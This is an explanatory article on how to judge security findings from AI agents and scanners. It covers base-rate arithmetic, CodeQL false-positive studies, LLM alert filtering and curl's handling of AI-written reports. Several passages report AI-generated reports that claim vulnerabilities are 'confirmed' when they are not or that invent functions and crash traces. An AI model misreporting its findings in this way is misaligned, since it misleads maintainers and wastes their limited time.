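# Evidentiary standards for security findings produced by AI agents

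## What is a security finding, and what does it claim?

A security finding is a claim that a specific security problem exists or a specific security event happened. "This shop's login page accepts any password" is a finding, and so is "someone copied the customer database on Tuesday night". Researchers, company security teams and automated scanners have produced findings for decades, and AI systems now produce them too. An autonomous security agent is an AI system that plans and carries out security work (reading code, running tools, testing, reporting) with little or no human direction at each step, and often nobody looks at its work until the report arrives.

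Attempts to automate the search for vulnerabilities are older than today's models. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) follows them through two contests set up by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The first, in 2016, predates language models. In the second, which ended in August 2025, the finalists' systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software already in use.

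A bug is a defect in software, whether or not it affects security. A vulnerability is a bug or design flaw that lets someone do what the system's security rules should prevent. CERT, a coordination centre for vulnerability reports, defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". An exploit is software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. A proof of concept is code or input that triggers the claimed problem. It may be just a file that makes a program crash.

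Someone who finds a problem normally reports it to a maintainer, a person responsible for the software project, who decides whether to accept the report. The first assessment, called triage, covers whether the report is real, whether the problem is a vulnerability, how serious it is, and whether the project already knows about it. Some companies and projects run a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports. An accepted vulnerability usually gets a CVE record, an entry in a public catalogue with an identifier, so that everyone who has to patch the flaw can be sure they mean the same one. Many software makers assign these identifiers for their own products. Bajaj and colleagues put the 2025 total at 48,244 CVE records.

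### How an agent arrives at a finding

Bajaj and colleagues describe an agent as a language model with tools that let it act and a memory of what it has done. The agent first maps the target's input points, components and outside libraries. It then narrows the search to the parts of the program and the kinds of flaw that look most promising, such as flaws in code that parses untrusted data. Next it forms a hypothesis about a specific flaw, often with a test input that should trigger it. It runs that input against the target or hands the candidate to another agent to check. If the test fails, the agent drops the candidate or collects more evidence and tries again, and it reports the candidates that remain at the end.

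The loop can be long. In one Linux case from the same paper, random testing had produced a crash that nobody could reliably repeat. The agent read the crash report, guessed that two threads were interfering with each other, and wrote test programs to check the guess. After several hours and many failures, one of them worked.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler arrangement, built around a model from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and gave the model one paragraph of instruction, essentially asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read code, ran the program, added debugging output as needed, and either said it had found no bug or wrote a report with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce it. The researchers then gave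 the report to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether the reported bug was real and interesting. For the most severe bugs, human specialists checked the report before any maintainer saw it.

The judging step varies a good deal. Memory errors have a good oracle, an automatic check of whether a test run demonstrated the claimed problem. The usual one is AddressSanitizer, which monitors a running program and stops it with an error trace when it touches memory it should not. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 bugs an earlier model sent to the makers of the Firefox browser were real.

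No comparable detector can tell whether a junior employee should be allowed to share a given document. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes an agent that looks largely for such mistakes in web applications. In the final stage, the agent rereads the source code with a fresh context. Its instructions require file names, line numbers and a realistic attack, but also allow it to conclude that nothing is wrong. GitHub's researchers then tried the attacks by hand on test installations. So "the agent confirmed it" may mean either that a program crashed under a reliable detector or that a model read the code twice.

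### Code, events and people

Anyone with the same version of a program can retest a claim about its code, such as that it contains a particular flaw. A claim about an event, such as a break-in at a particular machine, cannot be retested because the event is over, so the investigator must rely on its traces, mostly log entries.

Agents also make claims about events, usually while sorting alerts from a company's monitoring systems. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes an agent that must classify an alert as malicious, benign, uncertain or in need of further investigation, and has at most two rounds to investigate. The design in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) has stricter evidence requirements. One component proposes that the alert is true or false, cites entries in a ledger of evidence, and attaches a confidence between 0 and 1. A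 second component challenges that proposal from a separate context, and a third either decides or orders another round. The component that queries the logs contains no language model, so the ledger records the query results rather than a model's interpretation of them.

CERT distinguishes claims about code from claims about events, which are easy to confuse. It defines an incident as a violation or attempted violation of a security policy. An incident may involve no vulnerability at all, as when a thief logs in with a stolen password. A product can also be vulnerable while a particular server running it is not, if the flaw requires a setting that the server's owner never switched on.

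Claims that a particular person or group did something, which specialists call attribution, need yet another kind of evidence. Lin, a scholar of cyber policy, separates three targets: the machine an attack came from, the human at the keyboard, and the party ultimately responsible. The security company Mandiant covered all three in a 2013 report, from the internet addresses of control servers, to a person using the alias "ugly gorilla", to the Chinese army. Each step needs more evidence, since a server's address does not show who was typing, and the typist's name does not show who gave the orders. Lin lists technical forensics, human and signals intelligence, history and geopolitics as sources, and holds that every type of attribution involves some factual uncertainty. Naming the party ultimately responsible also raises legal and political questions that an agent with access only to log files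 cannot answer.

### Five claims in one report

Most of what agents report today concerns code. A vulnerability report looks like a single claim, but it contains five, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The behaviour is real: the program does what the report describes.
2. An attacker can reach it: someone other than the program's trusted user can set it off.
3. It breaks a security rule: the attacker gains something the system should have denied.
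4. It has the stated severity.
5. It is new: nobody has already reported or fixed it.

In an invented example, an agent examines a small photo-resizing program and reports a critical memory overflow. The program copies each line of its settings file into a 256-byte space without checking the length, so a 300-byte line overwrites adjacent memory. Attackers can sometimes use such an overwrite to take control of a program. The agent attaches the error trace from AddressSanitizer and a settings file with an overlong line.

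The behaviour is real. The maintainer loads the file and gets the same crash.

It is less clear whether an attacker can reach the flaw, because the settings file belongs to the user. But users of this program swap settings files on a forum, where an attacker could post a malicious one, so we can grant this part of the report too.

The example fails the security rule. The program's manual describes a setting that names a command to run after every resize. Anyone who can get a user to load a settings file can therefore already use this documented setting to run any command on that user's computer, so the overflow gives an attacker nothing extra. It is a bug and the maintainer should fix it, but it is not a vulnerability. Similarly, under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), behaviour should not count as a vulnerability unless it has a security impact,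 such as giving an attacker more access or making the target less available. GitHub's team gives a similar example, a command injection in a tool whose whole purpose is to run the user's scripts.

A very similar case occurred in May 2026 with curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Nesbitt (2026), in *not a security issue*, describes running AI-assisted scanners on curl's code. One scanner found a function that calls itself without limit, built a 150,000-line configuration file to prove it, and obtained a real stack-overflow trace. It filed the result as an ordinary bug because the user would have to run curl with a configuration supplied by the attacker. The scanner had read curl's published rules, which include a long list of real defects that the project does not treat as security issues. Among them are small memory leaks, most crashes that a malicious server can cause, and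 anything that depends on tricking a user into running a crafted command. Without such a list, a tool has to guess which defects the project treats as security issues.

Reporters can appeal when maintainers decide that a bug is not a vulnerability, which limits maintainers' ability to define their problems away, though the process is slow. In *a CVE dispute*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes a bug that made curl accept a certificate it should have refused, under a set of very unlikely conditions. Everyone involved agreed that the bug was real, and the project fixed it in December 2025 but declined to issue a CVE record. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that rules on such disputes. In June 2026 MITRE sided with curl because an attacker would already need privileges on the local machine.

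Once the rule fails, the resizer's "critical" label has nothing to describe. The label would have been wrong anyway. The curl project, for example, reserves that rating for flaws that a remote attacker can exploit easily, in a common configuration, without any action by the user. Severity often decides whether a report is worth sending. GitHub's team checked 91 results from its agent by hand. They could not reproduce 20, set aside 52 because the possible harm was slight, and kept 19. The agent's precision, the share of its findings that are true, is thus 78% if a finding only has to describe real behaviour, and 21% if the possible harm must also be more than slight. Carlini and colleagues report a better result for severity ratings. Contractors hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports.

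The remaining claim is that the flaw is new. If the resizer's maintainer searches the archive and finds the same overflow in a 2023 report, closed as an ordinary bug, the agent's report also fails here, although nothing in it is fabricated. Bajaj and colleagues had this problem with the core of Apple's operating system. Some of the flaws they found were real but already fixed, because the public source code lags behind the version on people's devices.

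If the same copying function also read the captions stored inside photographs, a stranger's picture could set off the overflow, and no user has agreed that opening a picture may run commands. The report would then pass the security rule, even though the faulty function is the same and the error trace is nearly the same. The deciding evidence is how the program is designed and how people use it, which the crash does not show. Carlini and colleagues found a flaw with this kind of history in FFmpeg, a video library. The underlying mistake dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganised the code around it.

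### Reproducibility, provenance and verification

People who ask for "proof" of a finding may want any of three things. Reproducibility means that others can get the same result. Provenance is the record of which system, inputs, target version and steps produced the finding. Verification means that someone competent has checked the claim.

A finding can have one of these without the others. An anonymous message with a working proof of concept is reproducible but has almost no provenance. The resizer report is reproducible and could include a perfect log of every step the agent took, but it would still mislead until someone who knew about the command setting looked at it. GitHub warns that a second run of its agent on the same code can give entirely different results, so others may be able to reproduce a crash but not the search that found it. A past event can't be rerun, so others can only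 re-examine the same records, and knowing where those records came from matters more.

Verification is the word most open to abuse. In May 2026, curl received a report that an unnamed person had generated for the project with Anthropic's Mythos model. The report had decent provenance, and according to its note on method, the model had rechecked every candidate against the source code. It listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) recounts that the security team spent some hours on the five and kept one, of low severity. Three were false positives that described behaviour already covered in curl's documentation, and one was "just a bug". A second pass by a model does remove errors, and GitHub's team defends the practice because the second pass starts with a fresh context and a different prompt. But a researcher also validates every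 report before it goes out, as Peter Stöckli of GitHub explained in an interview with Zorz (2026), *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*.

### Why good writing stopped being evidence

Maintainers once used a report's polish as a rough sign of care and a quick substitute for verification. A clear report that named the right functions, followed the data through them and explained the consequences took hours to write, and few people could write one without understanding the code. Language models can produce the same document in a minute or so, whether or not the flaw exists, while checking it takes as long as before. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* describes how plausible accounts of security problems have become easy to generate, leaving maintainers with the work of validating them.

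Worthless and excellent security reports can both come in fluent AI prose, so the writing no longer helps to tell them apart. In a May 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Stenberg announced instant bans for AI "slop" and said he had yet to see one valid security report made with AI help. A year later he credited AI tools with between two and three hundred bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, and praised how well the Mythos report explained its bugs.

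Cautious wording does not help much either. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found that findings hedged with words like "possibly" vastly outnumbered solid ones, and that each hedged finding took human attention to dismiss. SRLabs recommends that teams ask for evidence that can be tested and shown to be wrong before they spend time on a finding: a minimal input that reproduces the problem, a failing test case, or an argument that traces a path from data an outsider controls to the sensitive action. A maintainer can at least run a reproducer, though it can mislead in its own ways.

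## How often are automated scanners wrong?

Security teams used automated scanners long before they used agents, so scanner errors have been studied for longer and measured better. Those measurements are also directly relevant to agents, because some agents run scanners or start from a scanner's list of warnings.

Static analysers read source code without running it. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, converts a program into a database, and each of its queries searches that database for one kind of flaw. A typical query looks for a path from a source, where outside data enters the program, to a sink, an operation that could do damage, such as running a system command. To get through millions of lines of code, the analyser tracks data only approximately. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes a short Java program that stores a user's input in a lookup table under one key and a fixed,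 harmless text under another. The program then fetches the harmless text and puts it into a system command. CodeQL and a rival tool, Semgrep, both wrongly warn that user input can reach the command, because they track that outside data went into the table but not which entry came out.

Scanners for running systems send requests to a live service and judge it by the replies. Often the only clue is a version number, which the scanner compares with a list of vulnerable versions. Linux distributors routinely fix flaws in old versions without changing the main version number, so the scanner may report a flaw that the owner patched months ago. The scanner also misses flaws in anything its requests don't reach, such as pages behind a login.

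Intrusion detectors watch logs or network traffic for attacks. Some look for signatures, which are patterns left by known attacks, so they miss attacks that nobody has described yet. Others flag activity that is unusual for a given user or machine, which catches new attacks but also a lot of harmless activity. Signatures also cause false alarms. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports an interview in which a manager described a customer that sells a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also the database command for deleting a table, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, and the manager could not switch the signature off.

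### Precision and the base rate

Precision is the share of reported findings that are true. It is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the tool wrongly flags. A tool can have a very low false-positive rate and still produce mostly false reports.

Suppose a program has 10,000 code locations, 20 of which contain real flaws. A tool that catches 90% of the flaws and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless locations will report 18 real flaws and about 200 false ones. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is about 8%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would leave about 10 false reports and raise precision to about 64%. Catching all 20 flaws at the 2% rate would raise it only to about 9%.

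In general:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (the share of cases that are flawed), d is the share of flaws the tool catches, and f is the false-positive rate. When b is tiny, how often the tool's findings are wrong depends almost entirely on f.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this arithmetic to security alarms. The paper assumes a small site that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are true. That would mean roughly 100 false alarms a day at this site. One person could in theory check them all, but Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms any more.

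These site figures are assumptions, and nobody knows the true base rate of flaws in a large codebase. But the formula shows why an agent gains from choosing where to look. If the agent narrowed the 10,000 locations to 1,000 that still contained all 20 flaws, the same tool with the same 2% error rate would reach a precision of 48%.

### CodeQL on real Java projects

In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements for Java*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) ran CodeQL's security queries on 167 old versions of 110 Java projects. Each version contained a vulnerability with a CVE record. They counted an alert as true if its path ran through the code responsible for that vulnerability, and as false otherwise. The ten noisiest queries produced 19,456 false alerts, three quarters of them from two queries about what programs write to their logs.

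The researchers then drew 50 false results from each of the ten queries and read all 500 by hand to find out what had gone wrong.

| Why the alert was false | Share of the 500 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The program already blocks the attack | 36.6% | Apache Jena deletes a dataset named in a web request, but first checks that the dataset exists in its own registry |
| The code runs where no outside attacker can reach it | 29.4% | An offline evaluation tool in Apache Tika builds database commands from log files |
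| Only trusted people control the data or see the output | 27.6% | Apache Kylin uses a name from a request in a file path, but only administrators can send that request |
| The program does release a lock that seemed to stay closed | 5.0% | Apache RocketMQ releases the lock in a cleanup block |
| The final operation is harmless | 1.4% | Apache NiFi writes to an internal data stream, and the query mistook this for a web page |

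These shares come from an equal sample of each query's alerts, so weighting the logging queries by their volume would change them. But well over half of the sampled errors concern who can reach the code and what that person may already do. CodeQL had usually identified the code pattern correctly, and in the Kylin case a value from the request does end up in the file path, as it reported. Those alerts are wrong for the same reason as in the example of the photo resizer's settings file.

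This kind of knowledge is hard to build into a general tool. Sajadi and colleagues rewrote the queries to recognise the causes they had found. This removed 82% of the 500 results they had studied, but only 16% of the results in the full set. Many of the new rules referred to particular functions in particular projects.

CodeQL's precision in this study was roughly 0.1%. The ten queries reported 56 paths through the known vulnerabilities and about 52,000 other paths and locations. This figure understates CodeQL's precision, because the labelling rule counts any still unknown vulnerability as a false alert and because the researchers deliberately picked the noisiest queries. Perhaps more worrying, CodeQL found only seven of the 81 known vulnerabilities that these queries should have been able to find, so a clean scan is weak evidence that code is safe.

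### What analysts mean by a false alarm

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that review alarms from a company's network monitoring. They also interviewed 21 people in seven of these centres. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms, and two disagreed. The 99% in the paper's title is the impression of a single lead analyst, not a measurement. The analyst said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". Other participants' estimates varied. One found a real threat in 1 of every 100 alerts, and another in 50 of every 200.

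The interviews also showed that "false positive" can mean either an alarm with no security event behind it or what one interviewee called a benign trigger, where the detector correctly recognises what it was built to recognise but the activity is legitimate. For example, one signature repeatedly and correctly identified outdated versions of Java at companies that knew they were running them. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers, so the figure is a poor measure of how well the detectors work. It does show how little an alarm proves on its own, because a correct match with a signature establishes only that the pattern occurred. Someone who knows the company still has to find out whether anything bad happened.

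That person can be wrong too. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed twelve employees of one security operations centre alarms from their own workplace and asked which ones indicated real security problems. The employees were right in 83% of cases but could hardly ever justify their answers correctly. The sample is very small, but researchers and companies often grade tools against human verdicts, and if one in six of those verdicts is wrong, some of a tool's apparent errors will actually be human errors.

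### Correct reports that nobody acts on

Google's engineers call a warning an "effective false positive" if the developer took no positive action after seeing it, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*. So a correct warning counts as an error if the developer misunderstands and ignores it, but an incorrect warning doesn't if it leads the developer to tidy up confusing code.

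A scanner's error rate depends heavily on what counts as a false warning. In one week in 2009, hundreds of Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, an analyser for Java. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings and fixed 16%. If a bug report means that an engineer agreed with the warning, FindBugs was right nearly half the time. By Google's later definition, which counts unfixed warnings as effectively false, about five in six were false. Many of the unfixed bugs were real but not important enough to fix.

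Developers sometimes think a correct warning is wrong because of how it is worded. One Google check correctly warned that a text-formatting function would ignore some of the values passed to it, because the function accepts only one kind of placeholder. About once a week, a developer complained that the check was wrong. The complaints stopped after the team changed the message to name the placeholder the function accepts.

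Google therefore allows no effective false positives from a check that can stop a program from compiling, and up to 10% from a check that comments during code review. Reviewers can click "Not useful" on a warning, and the team disables analysers that draw too many of those clicks. Google put the overall effective false-positive rate at just below 5%. That rate is for a hand-picked set of mostly simple checks, many of them about code quality, and nearly all of them look at only one function at a time. A search for vulnerabilities that span many files could not easily meet the same limit. Coverity, which began selling a bug-finding tool in 2002, was more lenient. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, the company's account, reports that false positives easily cause problems when they make up more than 30% of results.

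*Long Term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, a paper from Amazon, describes precision as infeasible to measure on industrial code because nobody has a full list of the real flaws. Companies therefore track the fix rate instead, which is the share of warnings that lead to a code change.

For security findings, counting how often developers act on warnings can mislead. If a developer dismisses a correct warning about a vulnerability, the tool's score drops, but an attacker can still exploit the flaw. The effective rate is a much better guide to whether people will keep reading a tool's reports than to whether the reports are true.

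### Filtering scanner output with AI

A language model can read the code around a warning and judge whether the warning makes sense, much as a human reviewer would. Xiong and Zhang tested this on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java web programs from a foundation for web security. Of these, 1,415 contain a deliberate flaw and 1,325 look suspicious but are harmless. First they ran four ordinary scanners:

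| Scanner | Precision | Share of flaws caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 60.3% | 97.0% | 68.2% |
| Semgrep | 56.3% | 90.4% | 74.8% |
| SonarQube | 51.9% | 95.6% | 94.6% |
| Joern | 54.7% | 8.2% | 7.2% |

These precision figures are far higher than 0.1%, mostly because 51.6% of the benchmark's programs are flawed. A tool that flagged every program would have a precision of 51.6%, and SonarQube's is barely higher.

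The scanners together flagged 98.3% of the harmless programs. Xiong and Zhang gave the warnings to three agent frameworks (Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent), each run with three models, to judge whether each warning described a real vulnerability. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, reduced the false-positive rate to 6.3%. The same model without an agent framework, answering once from the flagged file, reduced it to 23.0%.

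The agent did better largely because it could look things up. In about half of the successful runs that the researchers examined, it had opened at least one other file. One warning concerned a database command that seemed to include text from a user's cookie, depending on the result of a calculation. The agent worked out that the calculation, 7 × 18 + 106, always gives 232, which is above the threshold of 200, so the program uses fixed text instead. DeepSeek Chat, however, did slightly worse as an agent than on its own, because it drifted from checking the warning it had received to looking for other problems, and then called the original warning true.

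The filter also dismissed real flaws. The best combination did so in 314 of the 1,411 vulnerable programs, or 22%. It dismissed only 1.1% of the flaws that let attackers insert commands into a database query, but 84.5% of the cases of weak hashing, where a program scrambles data with an outdated method. Recognizing weak hashing requires knowing which methods are outdated and whether that matters in the program, which the flow of data doesn't show. The agent often treated these warnings as mere advice on good practice.

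On the benchmark, the filtered results would have a precision of about 93%. In the program with 20 flaws in 10,000 locations, the same error rates would give about 16 true reports and 630 false ones, a precision of 2.4%.

### From the benchmark to real code

That calculation assumes that error rates are the same on real code, but there is good reason to doubt this. CodeQL caught 97% of the flaws in the benchmark but only 8.6% of the known vulnerabilities in the study by Sajadi and colleagues. The two studies used different queries and mixes of flaws, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to settings. Each benchmark program is a small web page handler with at most one flaw, of a type that scanners are built to detect. Real vulnerabilities are often spread over several files and depend on the project's conventions.

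Xiong and Zhang also tested their filters on real software. They ran CodeQL on old versions of Java projects with known vulnerabilities and drew 50 of the 3,426 alerts at random. A reviewer with six years of security and programming experience judged 31 of them false and 19 true. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, which had removed about 94% of the false alerts on the benchmark, recognised 64% of those in this sample and dismissed 5 of the 19 true alerts. OpenHands with GPT-5 recognised 93.3% of the false alerts, the highest share on this sample, but dismissed 12 of the 18 true alerts it processed.

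A test on C and C++ code went much better. The researchers chose five projects whose vulnerabilities were fixed well after Claude Sonnet 4's training ended, so the model could not have memorised the answers. SWE-agent with that model recognised 21 of 22 false alerts and wrongly dismissed one of 28 true ones. Without an agent framework, the model recognised 8 of the 22 false alerts, and it did no better when given all the files the agent had opened. The gain apparently came from following the evidence step by step rather than having more text to read.

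Each sample had only 50 alerts, so a few alerts can change these percentages considerably. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 both date from 2025, and current models may well do better. As with GitHub's agent, precision also depends on what counts as a true positive. In the Java sample, only 2 of the 50 alerts matched the project's known vulnerability, a precision of 4%. The reviewer accepted 17 more because they accurately described the code and fitted their category, which raises precision to 38%. Some of the C and C++ alerts were about unused variables, which are not a security risk.

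Results from inside a company are more encouraging. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) used 433 alarms from Tencent's advertising software, 328 of them false. Methods that combined a language model with conventional static analysis removed 94–98% of the false alarms and kept most of the true ones. The alarms covered only three common types of bug in one company's product, which probably made the task easier. Xiong and Zhang, whose filters handled many more types, advise against letting an agent suppress warnings automatically.

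### Filtering reports from outside

Companies now use similar filters on the vulnerability reports that people send them. Elastic, which makes search and security software, received more than 1,390 reports through its bug bounty programme in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes how a model first examines each report in eight stages and checks, among other things, who the realistic attacker is and whether that person already has equivalent access. A second AI reviewer assesses the report before receiving the first analysis. The system rejects about 70% of reports at this point and tries to reproduce some of the others on a throwaway machine, and a human makes every final decision.

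The system matched past human decisions on 85% of 764 old reports, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of them humans had rejected. If humans had rejected 80%, to take an invented figure, a program that rejected everything would match them 80% of the time. Elastic's precision figures are more informative. On a sample of 300 reports, five rounds of adjustment raised precision from 52% to 68%, so even after tuning, humans had rejected about a third of the reports that the system classified as valid.

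Elastic improved the system most by giving the model the company's past acceptance rate for each category of report, so that it would require more evidence in categories where nearly all earlier reports had failed. But the system also rejected valid reports of cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. The team discovered this only when it ran the system on its full archive of more than 3,300 reports, because the sample of 300 had contained too few reports of that flaw.

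Wrongly rejected reports are harder to catch than wrongly accepted ones, because an engineer who works on an accepted report will discover the mistake, while probably nobody looks again at a rejected one. Nitu's *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* describes a rule that the software company Splunk uses to address this. Splunk's system may call a report a duplicate, a false positive or a mistake in the customer's configuration only if it has affirmative proof. To reject a report as a duplicate, it must show that both reports have the same root cause and affect the same operation. To reject one because the product is meant to work that way, it must point to documentation, source code, configuration or the behaviour of the running product. Without such proof, the case stays open for a human, even if the system couldn't confirm the report. When the system checks code,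 two AI reviewers work separately, and it posts no verdict if they still disagree after comparing their findings.

The rule takes time, since every unproved rejection goes back to a person, and it doesn't guarantee that the proof is sound, because a model can misread documentation as easily as code. Nitu declines to give an accuracy figure such as "99% confidence" because it would mean nothing without a defined set of cases and known answers. Nitu reports instead that the earlier kinds of mismatch had stopped appearing after two months of corrections over hundreds of reviewed test runs. Elastic's rules also looked good on the reports its team used to tune them, but no longer did when the team tried them on the whole archive.

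## What happened when AI-written reports reached software maintainers?

Elastic and Splunk can pay engineers to build and maintain a filter for incoming reports. Many open-source projects have only a few maintainers, often volunteers, who read the reports themselves. The best-documented case is curl, which has an estimated thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. About 25 people, five of them maintainers, attended the annual meeting of curl's developers and their friends in Prague in May 2026 (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*).

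Curl is easier to study than most projects because it aims to publish every report it has dealt with, including the wrong ones. But its maintainers decide what counts as a vulnerability, so every confirmation rate for curl depends on their judgment of claims about their own code.

### Invented functions and made-up crashes

Before 2025, more than 15% of the vulnerability reports sent to curl described a real vulnerability, so the security team dismissed fewer than six others for each real one. In 2025, the number of reports more than doubled and the share that were real fell below 5%. The team then had to dismiss at least 19 reports for each real vulnerability.

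Some of the new reports were entirely fabricated. Stenberg (2026) examines one in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides from a talk he gave that October. The report blamed a function that does not exist in curl. Its crash, processor register contents and session from a debugger (a tool for pausing a program and inspecting its memory) were also fictitious. Debugger output, like good prose, had lost its value as evidence, and a maintainer still had to look up the function and perhaps run the test before answering. Stenberg mentions the burnout of replying "This isn't real" many times a day.

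AI tools also found real problems in curl that year. In October 2025 the maintainers finished working through a list of 809 possible issues from two AI-based products, ZeroPath and Aisle. They confirmed and fixed about 15% of them, or roughly 120, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. That figure includes ordinary bugs, so it can't be compared directly with the 15% for earlier vulnerability reports. The people who ran these tools worked with the project and stayed available afterwards, whereas the person who submitted the invented debugger session had apparently not even checked that the function existed.

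At the end of January 2026, curl closed its bug bounty. Stenberg hoped this would remove the incentive to send in worthless reports, and he expected the best researchers to keep reporting without pay. At the same time, the project moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub's built-in form.

The second decision, to take reports through GitHub, lasted less than a month. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) lists fifteen complaints about GitHub's form. The team could not publish invalid reports, label fabricated ones to keep statistics, or discuss a report without the reporter seeing the discussion. GitHub also emailed the full text of each report, which could leak a real vulnerability before it was fixed. Stenberg announced the return to HackerOne on 25 February, and it became the official place for reports again on 1 March 2026, still without rewards. Help Net Security's *AI is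 drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* originally omitted this return and was corrected in May.

During the month it took reports on GitHub, curl received only eight, one of them a real vulnerability. New reports came in as soon as its HackerOne inbox reopened, and Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] February 27, 2026* describes them as seemingly "just waiting" for it.

### Accurate reports in large numbers

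Stenberg had wondered whether returning to HackerOne would bring back the fabricated reports. It did not, but the project soon had more work than before. Stenberg (2026) points out in *Approaching zero bugs?* that the new tools find existing flaws rather than create them, and the program, which is nearly thirty years old, had plenty.

By April 2026 the share of reports that described a real vulnerability was back to 15–16%, and reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Because the confirmation rate had also more than tripled, real vulnerabilities were reaching the team at least six times as fast as the year before. Many of the other reports described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, puts the share of all reports that described "just a bug" at about 43% for the year up to November. Together, well over half of the reports now pointed to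 a real defect.

It is unclear why the fabricated reports stopped. Curl had ended its bounty payments, but the models had also improved, and CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won't stop the slop* attributes the change to the better models. Other projects' experience supports that explanation. When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon, people at 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend, and curl's decision about its own bounty can hardly have affected those projects. This was an informal poll of people who happened to see the question.

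Bounties probably still affect the quality of reports. In May 2026, GitHub, which still pays them, described a sharp rise in reports without demonstrated impact. By then, curl had largely stopped seeing fabricated reports. GitHub is a very different target from curl, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### The Mythos scan

The report from Anthropic's Mythos model reached curl on 6 May 2026, in the middle of this wave. Anthropic had withheld the model from general release because of its ability to find flaws, but had offered access to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed the contract and waited weeks for access, then accepted an offer from someone who already had it to run the scan for him. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code. The report opened with a warning that flaws in curl's most heavily used parts were unlikely because others had tested them thoroughly,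 and it listed none there.

The curl team accepted one of the report's five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. That 20% rate is close to the 15–16% for ordinary reports at the time, though five findings are too few to conclude much from. The report also described about twenty other bugs that the model did not consider vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found "barely any false positives" among them. So the model usually described the code's behaviour correctly, but most of its claims that an attacker could benefit from that behaviour were wrong.

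Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing" because he saw no sign that it found better flaws than earlier tools had. He qualified this comparison by noting that maintainers had already used those tools to remove many of the easier bugs, so a later tool would find less even if it were better. A single scan of a heavily tested program can't establish how good a model is. In September, another Anthropic tool found one of the worst flaws found in curl in years.

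### What an accurate report costs

A fabricated report takes some minutes or hours of a maintainer's time and tries their patience, but they can close it once it is clear that the function it describes does not exist. An accurate report requires more work. Someone has to verify the claim, judge how much it matters, write a patch, find the change that introduced the flaw, write a public advisory, and discuss all of this with the reporter and the rest of the team. Stenberg puts the effort at "hours to days per issue" and notes that better reports take more time. Most of the time goes into deciding what the problem is, and the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem.

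By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024. Stenberg was spending almost all of his days on them, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his working hours. Halfway through one release cycle the team had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, a record for the project. By November the total for 2026 was 81.

In 2025 maintainers were losing patience with false reports, but a year later they were struggling to find time to handle all the true ones. Bans and closed bounties may deter people who submit nonsense, but a project that wants to be secure can't turn away correct reports. People still advise Stenberg to ignore the "slop". He answers that ignoring a real vulnerability because AI found it would leave users exposed. He also says that fabricated reports have been "practically gone" since spring, and that he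 no longer calls accurate reports "slop" for being far too long.

Checking findings can cost far more than producing them. Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them would cost $128,000 if an engineer spent half an hour on each, about 400 times as much as the scan. The half hour is an assumption, and curl's experience suggests it is low for findings that turn out to be real.

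### A month without reports

curl accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July until the morning of 3 August 2026, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *curl summer of bliss*. One person emailed his private address, and he ignored the message. The rules for organisations that issue their own CVE records require an answer within 72 hours for some critical vulnerabilities. Stenberg had decided to risk missing that deadline, and no such case came up.

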